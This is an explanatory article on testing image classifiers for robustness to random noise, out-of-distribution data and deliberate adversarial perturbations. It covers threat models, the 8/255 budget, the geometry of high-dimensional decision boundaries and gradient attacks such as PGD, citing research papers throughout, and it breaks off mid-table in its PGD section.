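# Testing robustness against an active attacker, random perturbations and out-of-distribution inputs

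## What are the three ways of testing robustness?

In machine learning, robustness is a system's ability to keep giving correct answers when its inputs change. Developers usually measure accuracy on examples held back from training, which come from the same source as the training examples. In use, the system also receives pictures from noisy sensors, kinds of pictures that were not in the training data, and sometimes pictures that somebody has altered to fool it.

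Researchers test robustness separately against random perturbations, out-of-distribution inputs and active attackers. A random perturbation is a change, such as sensor noise, that is made without regard to the system. An out-of-distribution input comes from a different source than the training data, but nobody chose it to cause an error. An active attacker chooses inputs to make the system fail, using what they know or can learn about it. A system can be accurate on noisy inputs and only slightly less accurate on data from a new source, yet get every input wrong under attack.

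### Classifiers and their errors

Most of this research concerns image classifiers, programs that take an image and return one label from a fixed list. A modern classifier is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that developers set by training it on labelled examples. CIFAR-10, one of the most widely used test collections, contains 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. Every pixel has a red, a green and a blue brightness, so a photograph consists of 3,072 numbers. Each possible image is therefore a point in a 3,072-dimensional space, with these numbers as its coordinates.

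A classifier divides this space into labelled regions, and the decision boundary is the surface where the label changes. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) call all the inputs that a classifier gets wrong the error set, and they treat robustness to noise and robustness to attack as two measurements of that set. The noise measurement is the share of noisy images that fall inside the set, and the attack measurement depends on the distance from the original image to the nearest point in it. Both assume that a small alteration to an image, such as a little added grain, doesn't change its correct label.

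### One image through the three tests

One of the images Ford and colleagues used was a photograph of a panda from ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes. They made many noisy copies of it, shifting each brightness value by a separate random draw from a bell curve. The classifier labeled 0.1% of the copies as a miniature poodle.

To test with a different source, the tester shows the classifier other photographs of pandas instead of altering this one. Other people gathered those photographs in another way or from another place. Even a slight difference in source can lower accuracy. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) describes CIFAR-10.1, a new test set whose makers closely followed the procedure behind CIFAR-10 and drew on the same pool of images. A standard ResNet, a common type of network, is 8 to 9 percentage points less accurate on it than on CIFAR-10. Another set, CINIC-10, keeps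 the same task but takes images from ImageNet.

Ford and colleagues ran the attack with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the input to raise the model's error and returns it to the permitted range. They searched for a version of the panda photograph that the classifier would label a miniature poodle. The random noise had typically moved the photograph 31.4 units in straight-line distance through image space, while the attack caused an error after moving it 0.189 units. This gap is largely due to the geometry of spaces with so many dimensions.

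Papers differ in how they divide these tests. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) groups noise, simulated weather and attacks together as synthetic changes, and contrasts them with differences that arise in real data. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) sorts changes by whether they depend on the classifier. Its benchmark has 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, fog and snow, at five levels of severity. Even the most severe corruptions count as random perturbations, because they are made without using the model.

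### The tests as formulas

Let $x$ be an image, $y$ its correct label, $f$ the classifier and $f(x)$ the classifier's answer. $D$ is the distribution that the ordinary test images come from, and $\sim$ means "drawn from". The loss $L$ measures how wrong an answer is. In the simplest version, it is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for the right one. $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, or the average over all draws.

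With random noise, the quantity of interest is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim Q}\big[L(f(x+\delta),\,y)\big]$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the image and $Q$ is the distribution of the noise. With data from a different source, the images come unaltered from another distribution, $D'$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D'}\big[L(f(x),\,y)\big]$$

For the attacker, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the formula that the field has largely adopted, here in the same notation:

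$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\,L(f(x+\delta),\,y)\Big]$$

$S$ is the set of changes the attacker may make, and $\max$ picks the one with the highest loss. The formula still averages over images, but no longer over changes.

Because the maximum is inside the brackets, the attacker can choose a separate change for each image. Hendrycks and Dietterich write the formula in terms of accuracy and put the corresponding minimum outside the brackets. Read literally, their version describes a much weaker attacker, who must find one change that works on all images at once.

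If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the attacker's formula gives the share of images for which at least one allowed perturbation causes an error. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured robustness to both random noise and attack on the same ordinary ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10. The network classified 94.85% of the unmodified test images correctly. On the images it classified correctly, it was still right 97.64% of the time with uniform random noise of up to 8/255 per pixel. This is about 92.6% over the whole test set, counting images misclassified without noise as failures. AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, reduced accuracy to 0.0%.

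### Why sampling works for an average and not for a maximum

A tester can estimate the averages by running the classifier on a sample of images or noisy copies and taking the mean. The likely error of the estimate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of independent draws and does not depend on the number of pixels. With ten thousand photographs, a tester can estimate an accuracy near 95% to within about half a percentage point. Zhang and colleagues used 100 noisy copies per image.

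The highest loss among 100 random draws, however, is only a lower limit on the highest loss in $S$, and the draws don't show how far below the maximum it is. Testers can't check every permitted change, because at 8/255 each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 values, which makes roughly $10^{3780}$ versions of one image. A mathematical proof can sometimes establish how high the loss can go, though Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) noted in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that the available methods often worked only on networks designed for such proofs. Otherwise, testers use an attack to search for the maximum and accept an approximation.

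A successful search proves that the classifier can be fooled on that image, because anyone can feed it the altered picture and see the wrong label. If the search fails, a better attack might still have succeeded. Robust accuracy, the share of test images still classified correctly under the attacks used, is therefore an upper limit on the true figure. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) add in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* that stronger attacks give tighter limits.

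### The threat model

The formula for the attacker is meaningless without a definition of $S$. That definition is part of the threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted actions. Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence needs a threat model even if its designers aren't interested in security, because otherwise its claims are either impossible or trivially easy to refute. An attacker with no restrictions could replace the panda with a photograph of a bus, or tamper with the network's parameters.

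Goals depend on the application. For example, the defender of a malware detector may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless, not about false alarms.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model and its defence. The meaning of "black-box" varies. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) uses it for an attacker who knows nothing of the model's design or parameters and cannot query it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) allows the black-box attacker to submit inputs and see the resulting labels, perhaps up to some limit. The US standards agency NIST (2025) adds gray-box attacks for everything in between, such as an attacker who knows the network's architecture but not its parameters. A result against "black-box attacks" is therefore hard to interpret unless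 the paper specifies what access the attacker had.

Carlini and colleagues justify granting an attacker complete knowledge with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that designers should assume the enemy knows how the system works. A defender may keep a small secret, like a cipher's key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Fresh randomness at each use meets both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can work it out by subtraction. Robustness to a white-box attacker also implies robustness to a black-box one, but not the reverse. Full knowledge includes knowledge of the defence itself, so serious evaluations use adaptive attacks, which are designed or adjusted for the particular defence.

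### What 8/255 allows

The usual limit on the attacker's actions is the L-infinity norm. The L-infinity norm of a change is the size of its largest single component:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the change to the $i$-th brightness value and $\varepsilon$ is the budget. At $\varepsilon=8/255$ no value may move by more than 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range. For three grey pixels this means:

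| Pixel | Original brightness | Permitted brightness |
|---|---|---|
| Dark | 3 | 0 to 11 |
| Middle | 120 | 112 to 128 |
| Bright | 250 | 242 to 255 |

An attacker may lower the dark pixel by 3, raise the middle one by 8 and lower the bright one by 8 in the same image. The norm of that change is 8 steps. Raising only the middle pixel, by 9, exceeds the limit, even though it alters less than half as much brightness in total. Any number of pixels may change. In a colour image, the limit applies to red, green and blue separately.

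Kannan and colleagues call this a simplified task. They chose it because it suits benchmarks, and they expect real attackers to use other methods. Carlini and colleagues agree that it matches real threats imperfectly, but they defend it by arguing that a model that fails this task will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

### Two meanings of "targeted"

In research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, a targeted attack aims for a particular wrong answer. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives formulas for targeted and untargeted attacks. In the notation above, with $x'$ for the altered image, a targeted attack succeeds if $f(x')=t$, where $t$ is one wrong label chosen in advance. An untargeted attack succeeds if $f(x')\neq y$. In Gilmer and colleagues' example, a targeted attacker needs a cat to be labelled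 as a dog, while an untargeted attacker accepts any label except cat. In everyday security advice, a targeted attack is instead one that singles out a victim. *Cyber security for business*, an advice page for firms in Northern Ireland, contrasts it with attacks that hit as many devices or users as possible. An untargeted attack in the research sense is still an active attack, and the attacker may well have one particular victim in mind.

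The untargeted goal is easier to reach, since every targeted success is also an untargeted one. For the panda photograph, Ford and colleagues found an error at distance 0.189 when aiming for "miniature poodle". When they allowed any wrong label, they found one at 0.024 ("indri", a kind of lemur), about eight times closer.

For a defence, though, resisting untargeted attacks is a stronger claim than resisting targeted ones, because any error counts against it. Kannan and colleagues nonetheless reported only targeted results on ImageNet for their defence, adversarial logit pairing, which trains a network to produce similar internal scores for an image and its attacked copy. They argued that an untargeted attack on ImageNet may only make the network confuse two similar breeds of dog. That is a fair point about how much harm an attack does, but Engstrom and colleagues objected that it does not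 apply to showing that a defence is secure.

Kannan and colleagues claimed 27.9% accuracy under targeted attacks at 16/255. On the models released with the code, Engstrom and colleagues reduced this to 0.6%. Their targeted attacks produced the chosen label 98.6% of the time, and their untargeted attacks left 0.1% accuracy. Kannan and colleagues replied that their own figures came from other models, which they had not released. So even the weaker claim of robustness to targeted attacks failed on the released models, and the strength of the attacker's search mattered more than whether the attack was targeted.

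Carlini and colleagues advise testers to try both targeted and untargeted attacks, because aiming at each wrong label in turn sometimes finds errors that a single untargeted run misses, even though the untargeted goal is easier.

### Why test the worst case at all

Carlini and colleagues give three motives for testing robustness. The clearest is security, because someone gains when a spam filter, malware detector or ad-blocker makes a mistake. They are less convinced by the common example of altering road signs to fool self-driving cars, since few real attackers would have a financial reason to do this.

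Another reason to test against an attacker is to guard against unforeseen failures that happen without one. Suppose a system fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, so random testing can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails. If a determined attacker cannot make the system fail, that is strong evidence that random changes won't either, at least within the range of changes the attacker was free to try. However, a successful attack does not show that random changes will often cause failures. AutoAttack made the ResNet-18 of Zhang and colleagues misclassify every image, but random noise of the same maximum size seldom did.

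The remaining motive is to compare machines with people. On some tasks where machines are normally more accurate than people, an attacker can reduce a machine's accuracy to that of random guessing with changes that would not mislead even a poorly informed person. Carlini and colleagues take this as a sign that people and machines make decisions in fundamentally different ways, though they add in a footnote that people under time pressure also appear vulnerable to some adversarial examples.

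The design of a robustness test should depend on the reason for running it. Someone protecting a spam filter from senders who cannot access the model would run a very different evaluation from someone measuring the worst-case robustness of a car's vision system.

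## Why does an attacker find errors that random noise misses?

Random noise raises some pixel values in an image and lowers others regardless of how the classifier uses them, so most of its effects on the answer cancel out. An attacker chooses the changes so that they all push the answer the same way, and across thousands of pixel values these tiny effects add up to a large one. The difference is easiest to calculate for a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

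### The linear case

Suppose a classifier has to tell cats from dogs. It computes the score

$$s(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i x_i+b$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th brightness value, $w_i$ is its weight, $b$ is a constant and $d$ is the number of values, or the dimension. It answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. If a photograph of a cat has a score of 1, its margin is 1, and any change that lowers the score by more than that causes an error.

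A change $\delta$ moves the score by $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$. An attacker who may move each value by at most $\varepsilon$ does the most damage by using the full $\varepsilon$ everywhere, lowering the values with positive weights and raising those with negative weights. Each value then lowers the score by $\varepsilon|w_i|$, and together they lower it by

$$\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|=\varepsilon\|w\|_1$$

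where $\|w\|_1$, the L1 norm, is the sum of the sizes of the weights.

Now suppose that a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by $\varepsilon$. The average movement of the score is zero. Its variance, or average squared movement, is the sum of the variances of the separate terms, which are $\varepsilon^2w_i^2$ each. The standard deviation, which is the typical size of the movement, is therefore

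$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}=\varepsilon\|w\|_2$$

where $\|w\|_2$, the L2 norm, is the ordinary straight-line length of the list of weights. The attacker's advantage is the ratio $\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$. If all the weights have the same size $c$, this is $dc/(\sqrt{d}\,c)=\sqrt{d}$.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses the attacker's half of this calculation to argue that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. Earlier explanations had blamed extreme nonlinearity. The paper points out that the permitted change to each value stays the same as the dimension grows, but the combined effect of these changes on the score can grow in proportion to the dimension.

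A linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a collection of small grey images of digits, had an error rate of 1.6%. The attack raised it to 99% with a budget of 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The budget is large, but MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and people can still read the altered digits easily. The pattern of changes doesn't look like a 3 or a 7.

### A worked example at 8/255

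A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 brightness values. Suppose every weight is 0.02 or −0.02, the margin is 1, and $\varepsilon$ is 8/255, or about 0.0314 on a scale from 0 to 1. Then $\|w\|_1$ is 61.44 and $\|w\|_2$ is about 1.109.

| | Attacker's signs | Random signs |
|---|---|---|
| Change to each value | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| L2 length of the whole change | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| Typical distance covered towards the boundary | 1.74 | 0.031 |
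| Typical movement of the score | 1.93 | 0.035 |

The attacker can move the score by almost twice the margin, and would succeed with a budget of little more than 4/255. With random signs, crossing the margin takes a change of 28.8 standard deviations. An error requires at least 2,333 of the 3,072 signs to match the attacker's choice, but random signs match 1,536 on average, with a standard deviation of about 28. The probability of an error is roughly $10^{-190}$.

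Both changes have length 1.74 and differ only in direction. The decision boundary is 0.90 units from the image (the margin divided by $\|w\|_2$), so both are long enough to reach it. The attacker's change points straight at the boundary, while a random change runs almost parallel to it. Each value would have to move by about 230 of the 255 steps for random signs to cause an error even one time in six, and changes that large would destroy the picture.

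### Unequal weights

If a classifier uses only one pixel, $\|w\|_1$ and $\|w\|_2$ are equal and the attacker has almost no advantage, since random noise pushes that pixel in the right direction half the time. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) covers the cases between this and the worked example. It compares the amount of uniform noise that causes errors at a small fixed rate with the smallest L-infinity change that causes an error. For a linear classifier, the ratio of the first to the second is $\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$, up to constant factors. If the weights point in a random direction, this is about $0.8\sqrt{d}$, or 44 for a CIFAR-10 image. The attacker's advantage therefore depends on the classifier using many values at once, but not on it weighting them equally as in the worked example.

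They also tested this on VGG-19, a neural network for ImageNet, and accurately estimated its tolerance to noise from the size of the smallest attack. Their calculation also explains why networks cope well with coarse image compression. Rounding brightness values acts much like adding uniform noise. In one experiment with 8,000 images, the brightness values in most images could be rounded to about 3 bits, which visibly distorted the images, before the network changed its answer.

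An accurate classifier may depend on something that people hardly see. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) illustrates this with images of a single bright line, either vertical or horizontal. Every pixel was slightly brighter in the images with vertical lines and slightly darker in the others. A linear classifier can get every image right by adding up the pixels, without using the line's direction. In a 50-by-50 image whose line had a brightness of 1, shifting each pixel by 0.002 was enough to bring this classifier to its decision boundary. Random noise mostly cancels in the sum, so a random perturbation vector had to be at least 15 times as long as that shift to cause errors 1% of the time.

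The same paper proves that a linear classifier's tolerance to noise of a fixed length is about $\sqrt{d}$ times its tolerance to attack. At an error rate of 1%, the factor lies between $0.31\sqrt{d}$ and $1.07\sqrt{d}$. On handwritten 4s and 5s, a linear classifier tolerated noise of length 0.97 but attacks of only 0.08 on average. For comparison, the average distance from a digit to the nearest example of the other digit was 0.72.

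### An attacker with only some of the dimensions

In the linear case, an attacker who can choose every value has an advantage of up to $\sqrt{d}$. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, asked how much of this advantage remains when the attacker loses most of that choice. They drew $m$ random directions in image space and let the attacker change the image only by combining them, in any amounts. The set of all such combinations is called a random subspace of dimension $m$. If $m$ is 1, the attacker has a single random direction, which is equivalent to random noise, and if $m$ equals $d$, there is no restriction.

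Let $r^*$ be the smallest change that causes an error, and $r_S^*$ the smallest one within the random subspace, both measured by L2 length. For a linear classifier, with high probability,

$$\|r_S^*\|_2\approx\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;\|r^*\|_2$$

The constants hidden in the approximation are close to 1 once $m$ reaches a few hundred.

The distance from an image to the boundary is its margin divided by the length of the weight vector, and an attacker restricted to a subspace can use only the part of that vector that lies inside it. A random $m$-dimensional subspace of the $d$-dimensional input space contains on average $m/d$ of the vector's squared length, and so about $\sqrt{m/d}$ of its length. A change within the subspace must therefore be about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as an unrestricted one to move the score as far.

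With 1% of the dimensions, the attacker has a hundredth of the squared length, and so a tenth of the length, and needs a change about ten times the minimum. In the worked example, 1% is about 31 dimensions, and the required length rises from 0.90 to about 9. Along a single random direction it is on the order of 50, so being able to choose a direction within even 1% of the dimensions gives the attacker most of the advantage over noise.

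Whether people would notice a change ten times the minimum depends on the image and the network. In one demonstration, researchers altered a picture using only combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", written across it in different places and sizes. The picture had about 228 times as many dimensions as the attacker could use. They still found an invisible combination that made the network answer "pineapple". These directions were not truly random, so the theorem does not quite cover this case.

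The boundaries of a neural network are curved, and for them the theorem needs a limit on the curvature. The paper measures curvature by the largest ball that touches the boundary at a point without crossing it. The curvature $\kappa$ is 1 divided by the radius of that ball at the worst point. If $r^k$ is the smallest change that reaches the boundary with wrong class $k$, the condition is

$$\kappa\,\|r^k\|_2\le\frac{0.2}{\zeta}\cdot\frac{m}{d}$$

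where $\zeta$ is a constant that is at least 1 and approaches 1 as $m$ grows. The condition applies to every wrong class with a boundary near the image. If it holds, the result for linear classifiers carries over with additional factors of 0.875 below and 1.45 above. For an attacker with 1% of the dimensions, the ball's radius has to be at least 500 times the distance to the boundary. With fewer dimensions the boundary must be flatter still, because the attacker has to travel farther to reach it.

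### Are real boundaries flat enough?

$\kappa$ is hard to compute for a real network because it depends on the worst point of the whole boundary, so Fawzi and colleagues tested the theorem's conclusion instead. On four networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they searched for the smallest attacks inside random subspaces. In subspaces with 1% of the dimensions, these attacks were on average only 4% to 10% longer than the formula gives. In two-dimensional slices, the boundaries also looked nearly straight, except at corners where the regions of several classes met.

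Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured curvature at individual points of the boundary. For CIFAR-10 test images, they found the nearest error, then the nearest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly with each new direction, and the boundary usually stayed close in the directions between them. The errors near an image fill broad regions, and random noise misses them because it seldom moves the image far enough towards them. This is evidence against an early idea that adversarial examples are isolated pockets, too small for random noise to hit.

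The boundaries curved much more along the directions that attacks use than along random ones. That fits the formula's success, because the formula concerns random subspaces. Adversarial training, which means training a network on attacked inputs, flattened the boundaries and moved them farther from the images.

A stronger objection to the linear explanation is that a network may not act as a single linear function between an image and its attacked copy. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they divide image space into many small regions and act as a different linear function in each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a method for finding exactly where a straight line passes from one region into another. An image and its attacked copy turned out to lie in different regions, and a line in the attack direction crossed more boundaries than a line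 in a random direction.

This refutes the assumption that a network is exactly linear between an image and its attacked copy. The square-root formula can still hold, because it requires the boundary to be nearly flat but allows the score to rise unevenly on the way there. The weights can change a little at every crossing while most of the small pushes still add up. The linear model therefore estimates distance well for the networks in these experiments, even though it is wrong about the details of how they compute their answers.

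### Estimating the nearest error from noise

The calculation also works in reverse, from the error rate in noise to the distance of the nearest error. Take Gaussian noise, the bell-curve noise of the panda example, with standard deviation $\sigma$. Only the part of the noise that points straight at a flat boundary matters. That part is itself a single draw from the same bell curve, whatever the dimension. If the boundary is at distance $D$, noisy copies cross it whenever this draw exceeds $D$. Ford and colleagues write the result as

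$$D=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the error rate and $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share $\mu$ of the curve to its left. This number is negative for error rates below one half, so $D$ is positive.

With an error rate of 1% at $\sigma=0.1$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33, and the nearest error is 0.23 units away. The formula doesn't depend on the dimension $d$, but the typical length of the noise does, because it is $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. In three dimensions this length is 0.17, so most noisy copies are closer to the original than the nearest error is. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions it is 5.54, about 24 times the distance to the nearest error, so a classifier can be right on 99% of noisy copies at that typical distance and still be wrong on an input only 0.23 away.

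Ford and colleagues tested whether real networks follow the formula. For each image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, this noise level and the distance to the error were related much as they would be in a linear classifier. An adversarially trained network departed from the formula most, with errors farther away than the formula predicts.

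For the panda photograph, the formula gives a distance of 0.246 to the nearest "miniature poodle" error, somewhat farther than the one the attack found at 0.189. The formula applies to only one flat boundary at a time, so the rate of "miniature poodle" errors gives no information about the boundary with "indri", which is much closer.

### What the isoperimetric inequality proves

The distances so far depend on the boundary being roughly flat. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about the bell curve, gives a similar result for any classifier, but it applies to noisy images rather than clean ones.

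The best-known isoperimetric inequality states that of all shapes with a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. In the Gaussian version, probability replaces area. Suppose that noisy copies of an image fall into an error set $E$ with probability $\mu$, and then enlarge $E$ by adding every point within distance $t$ of it. Of all the sets with the same $\mu$, the one that gains the least probability is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. For any other set,

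$$P\big(\text{distance from a noisy copy to }E\le t\big)\;\ge\;\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+\frac{t}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve to the left of $z$. The right-hand side reaches one half when $t=-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. The median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is therefore at most the distance in the previous formula. With a 1% error rate at $\sigma=0.1$, at least half of all noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99% lie within 0.47 of one. No choice of architecture or training method can change this without lowering the error rate in noise.

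Ford and colleagues used PGD to estimate these median distances for five networks, with 1,000 noisy copies of each test image. The distances were already close to the theoretical maximum, so for noisy images a better-shaped boundary could improve these networks only slightly. A substantial improvement would require them to make fewer errors in noise.

The inequality doesn't imply that there is an error near the clean image. In 3,072 dimensions, almost all the noisy copies lie in a thin shell about 5.54 units from the clean image. A classifier could be right everywhere within 5.71 units of that image and wrong everywhere beyond. About 1% of the noisy copies would then be errors, and a typical copy would be only 0.17 units from an error, as the inequality requires. But an attacker who started from the clean image would have to move it 5.71 units to reach an error.

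The evidence about clean images therefore comes from attacks on real networks, whose boundaries were flat enough for the linear formula. One exception is an adversarially trained MNIST network, described by Ford and colleagues, that resisted small changes to clean digits but was less accurate than an ordinary network on noisy ones. It appears to round each pixel to black or white, which removes small changes and makes its behaviour far from linear.

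### Does high dimension make attacks inevitable?

Other researchers have used the same kind of geometry to try to prove that clean images must lie near an error. These proofs need an assumption about how the images are distributed. One version assumes that a class of images is spread smoothly over all of image space and that the classifier assigns less than half of that space to the class. If the dimension is high enough, nearly all images in the class will then be near a boundary, even if the classifier is perfect.

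The proof assumes a limit on how densely the images of a class are packed, and real photographs don't fit that assumption well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, cautions that they may lie near a structured surface of much lower dimension. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) checked this in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* by shrinking the same high-resolution pictures to a range of sizes. As the resolution rose, each class occupied an exponentially smaller part of image space. When classes are packed this tightly, the proof gives no useful guarantee.

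Yet attacks became easier as the resolution rose, on many kinds of network. Attackers needed less distortion per pixel, on average, to reach a given success rate, and less extra distortion to aim for a particular wrong label. High dimension thus helps attackers in practice, but nobody has proved that it makes robust classification of photographs impossible. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is mainly the geometry and the data or the design of the networks.

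In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose that the cause is the size of the regions a network assigns to its classes. They started from images of pure noise and adjusted each one until a standard CIFAR-10 network was more than 90% confident of a chosen class. These images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, whereas real photographs of one class varied in 10 to 20. If the network's "cat" region extends in almost every direction, every photograph of a dog is likely to be close to it. Among 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional class regions were more robust.

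This explanation is compatible with the linear one, since the region on one side of a flat boundary also has the full number of dimensions. But the measurement may be partly circular. If a network is easy to fool, small adjustments make it confident, and the adjusted images keep most of the variety of the noise they started from. A high dimension count could therefore be a sign of vulnerability as much as a cause of it.

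### How many random trials does it take?

Suppose that a random trial causes a failure with probability $p$. It misses with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent trials all miss with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For the earlier example of a system that fails once in a billion trials, this gives:

| Number of random trials | Chance of finding a failure |
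|---|---|
| 1 million | just under 0.1% |
| 100 million | 9.5% |
| 1 billion | 63% |
| 3 billion | 95% |
| 10 billion | 99.995% |

If a failure occurs on average once in a billion random trials, a set of a billion trials will miss it 37% of the time, because some sets contain two or more failures and others contain none. To have a 95% chance of finding a failure that occurs with probability $p$ per trial, a tester needs about $3/p$ trials. A tester who has run a million trials without a failure can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about three in a million.

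The failure rates that matter for robustness to attack can be far lower than that. Ford and colleagues calculated that, assuming a flat boundary, the error rate in noise with $\sigma=0.6$ would have to be below $10^{-15}$ for the nearest error to be more than 5 units away. Confirming this for a single image would take about $3\times10^{15}$ trials. In the worked example, random signs cause an error with a probability of about $10^{-190}$, so no feasible number of trials would reveal one, but the attacker can cause an error with half the budget.

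### Searching with feedback

An attacker can use the result of each trial to choose the next one, whereas random testing ignores earlier results. The most useful feedback is the gradient, which lists how quickly the loss rises as each brightness value rises. One forward and one backward pass through the network compute all 3,072 of these numbers.

Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

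$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big)$$

Here $L$ is a smooth version of the loss, $\nabla_x$ is its gradient with respect to the image, and $\operatorname{sign}$ replaces each number by +1 or −1. For a linear classifier with two classes, this is the worst change that the budget permits. In the worked example, a single gradient calculation finds the change that random signs would produce about once in $2^{3072}$ attempts.

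For a neural network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so it is only reliable near the image where it was calculated. A single step still worked well on early networks. With the same budget of 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues made an MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of test digits. PGD takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one, so it can follow a curved decision boundary.

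An attacker without access to the gradient can still learn from the classifier's outputs. If the attacker can see the score of the linear classifier in the worked example, they can raise one brightness value at a time and note whether the score goes up or down. After 3,073 queries, including one for the original image, the attacker has the sign of every weight.

In the simple case of a linear classifier, the attack works even if the attacker sees only the label. The attacker blends the cat photograph with one of a dog until the label is just about to change. A slight increase in a single value then tips the label to cat or dog, depending on the sign of that value's weight. Testing every value takes a few thousand queries, and finding the right blend takes a few dozen more. A linear classifier's weights are the same for every image, so the attacker can apply the signs learned from the blend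 to the original photograph. Against a neural network, the attacker would have to repeat the measurements as the image changed.

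## How is robustness at 8/255 measured?

In the standard test at 8/255, the attacker has full knowledge of the network, and the tester counts the images that the network still labels correctly. Mądry and colleagues introduced this test in 2017, when they trained and tested a CIFAR-10 network against changes of up to 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. The limit has stayed the same since, but attacks have become stronger, so a robustness score depends on which attacks the tester used.

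### Where the budget comes from

Mądry and colleagues did not say why they chose 8 rather than 6 or 10. They wanted the permitted changes to cover images that look alike to people, and they noted that the field would need better measures of similarity than the L-infinity norm. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) later adopted 8/255 for a public ranking of robust classifiers. They took the figure from earlier papers, on the principle that the permitted changes should be too small to change any image's correct label.

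Many budgets would meet that condition. The budget can be at most half the brightness scale, because an attacker with more than that can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. Mądry and colleagues made this objection to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is about a sixteenth of the limit. For the nearly black-and-white digits of MNIST, they used 0.3, which is almost ten times as large. Some papers round 8/255 to 0.031, or about 7.9/255, which makes the test very slightly easier for the defender.

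For ImageNet, RobustBench uses 4/255, and Croce and colleagues give no specific reason for the smaller figure. The reason is probably that ImageNet networks are harder to defend. At the common size of 224 by 224 pixels, an ImageNet picture has 150,528 brightness values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 picture, so an attacker can add up far more small changes. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested an ImageNet network trained to resist attacks. Even at 4/255, attacks cut its accuracy from 63.4% to 27.6%. The need to keep the correct label can hardly explain the smaller figure, since people still recognise a photograph after a change of 8/255, and Kannan and colleagues had tested ImageNet networks at 16/255.

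### How PGD works

Projected gradient descent, the attack that Mądry and colleagues used for both training and testing, repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}),y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x^t$ is the altered image after $t$ steps and $\alpha$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi$ moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. The attack usually starts from a random image within the budget. The table shows one update with a step size of 2 for three grey pixels.

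| | Dark pixel | Middle pixel | Bright pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original brightness | 3 | 120 | 250 |
| Permitted range | 0 to 11 | 112 to 128 | 242 to 255 |
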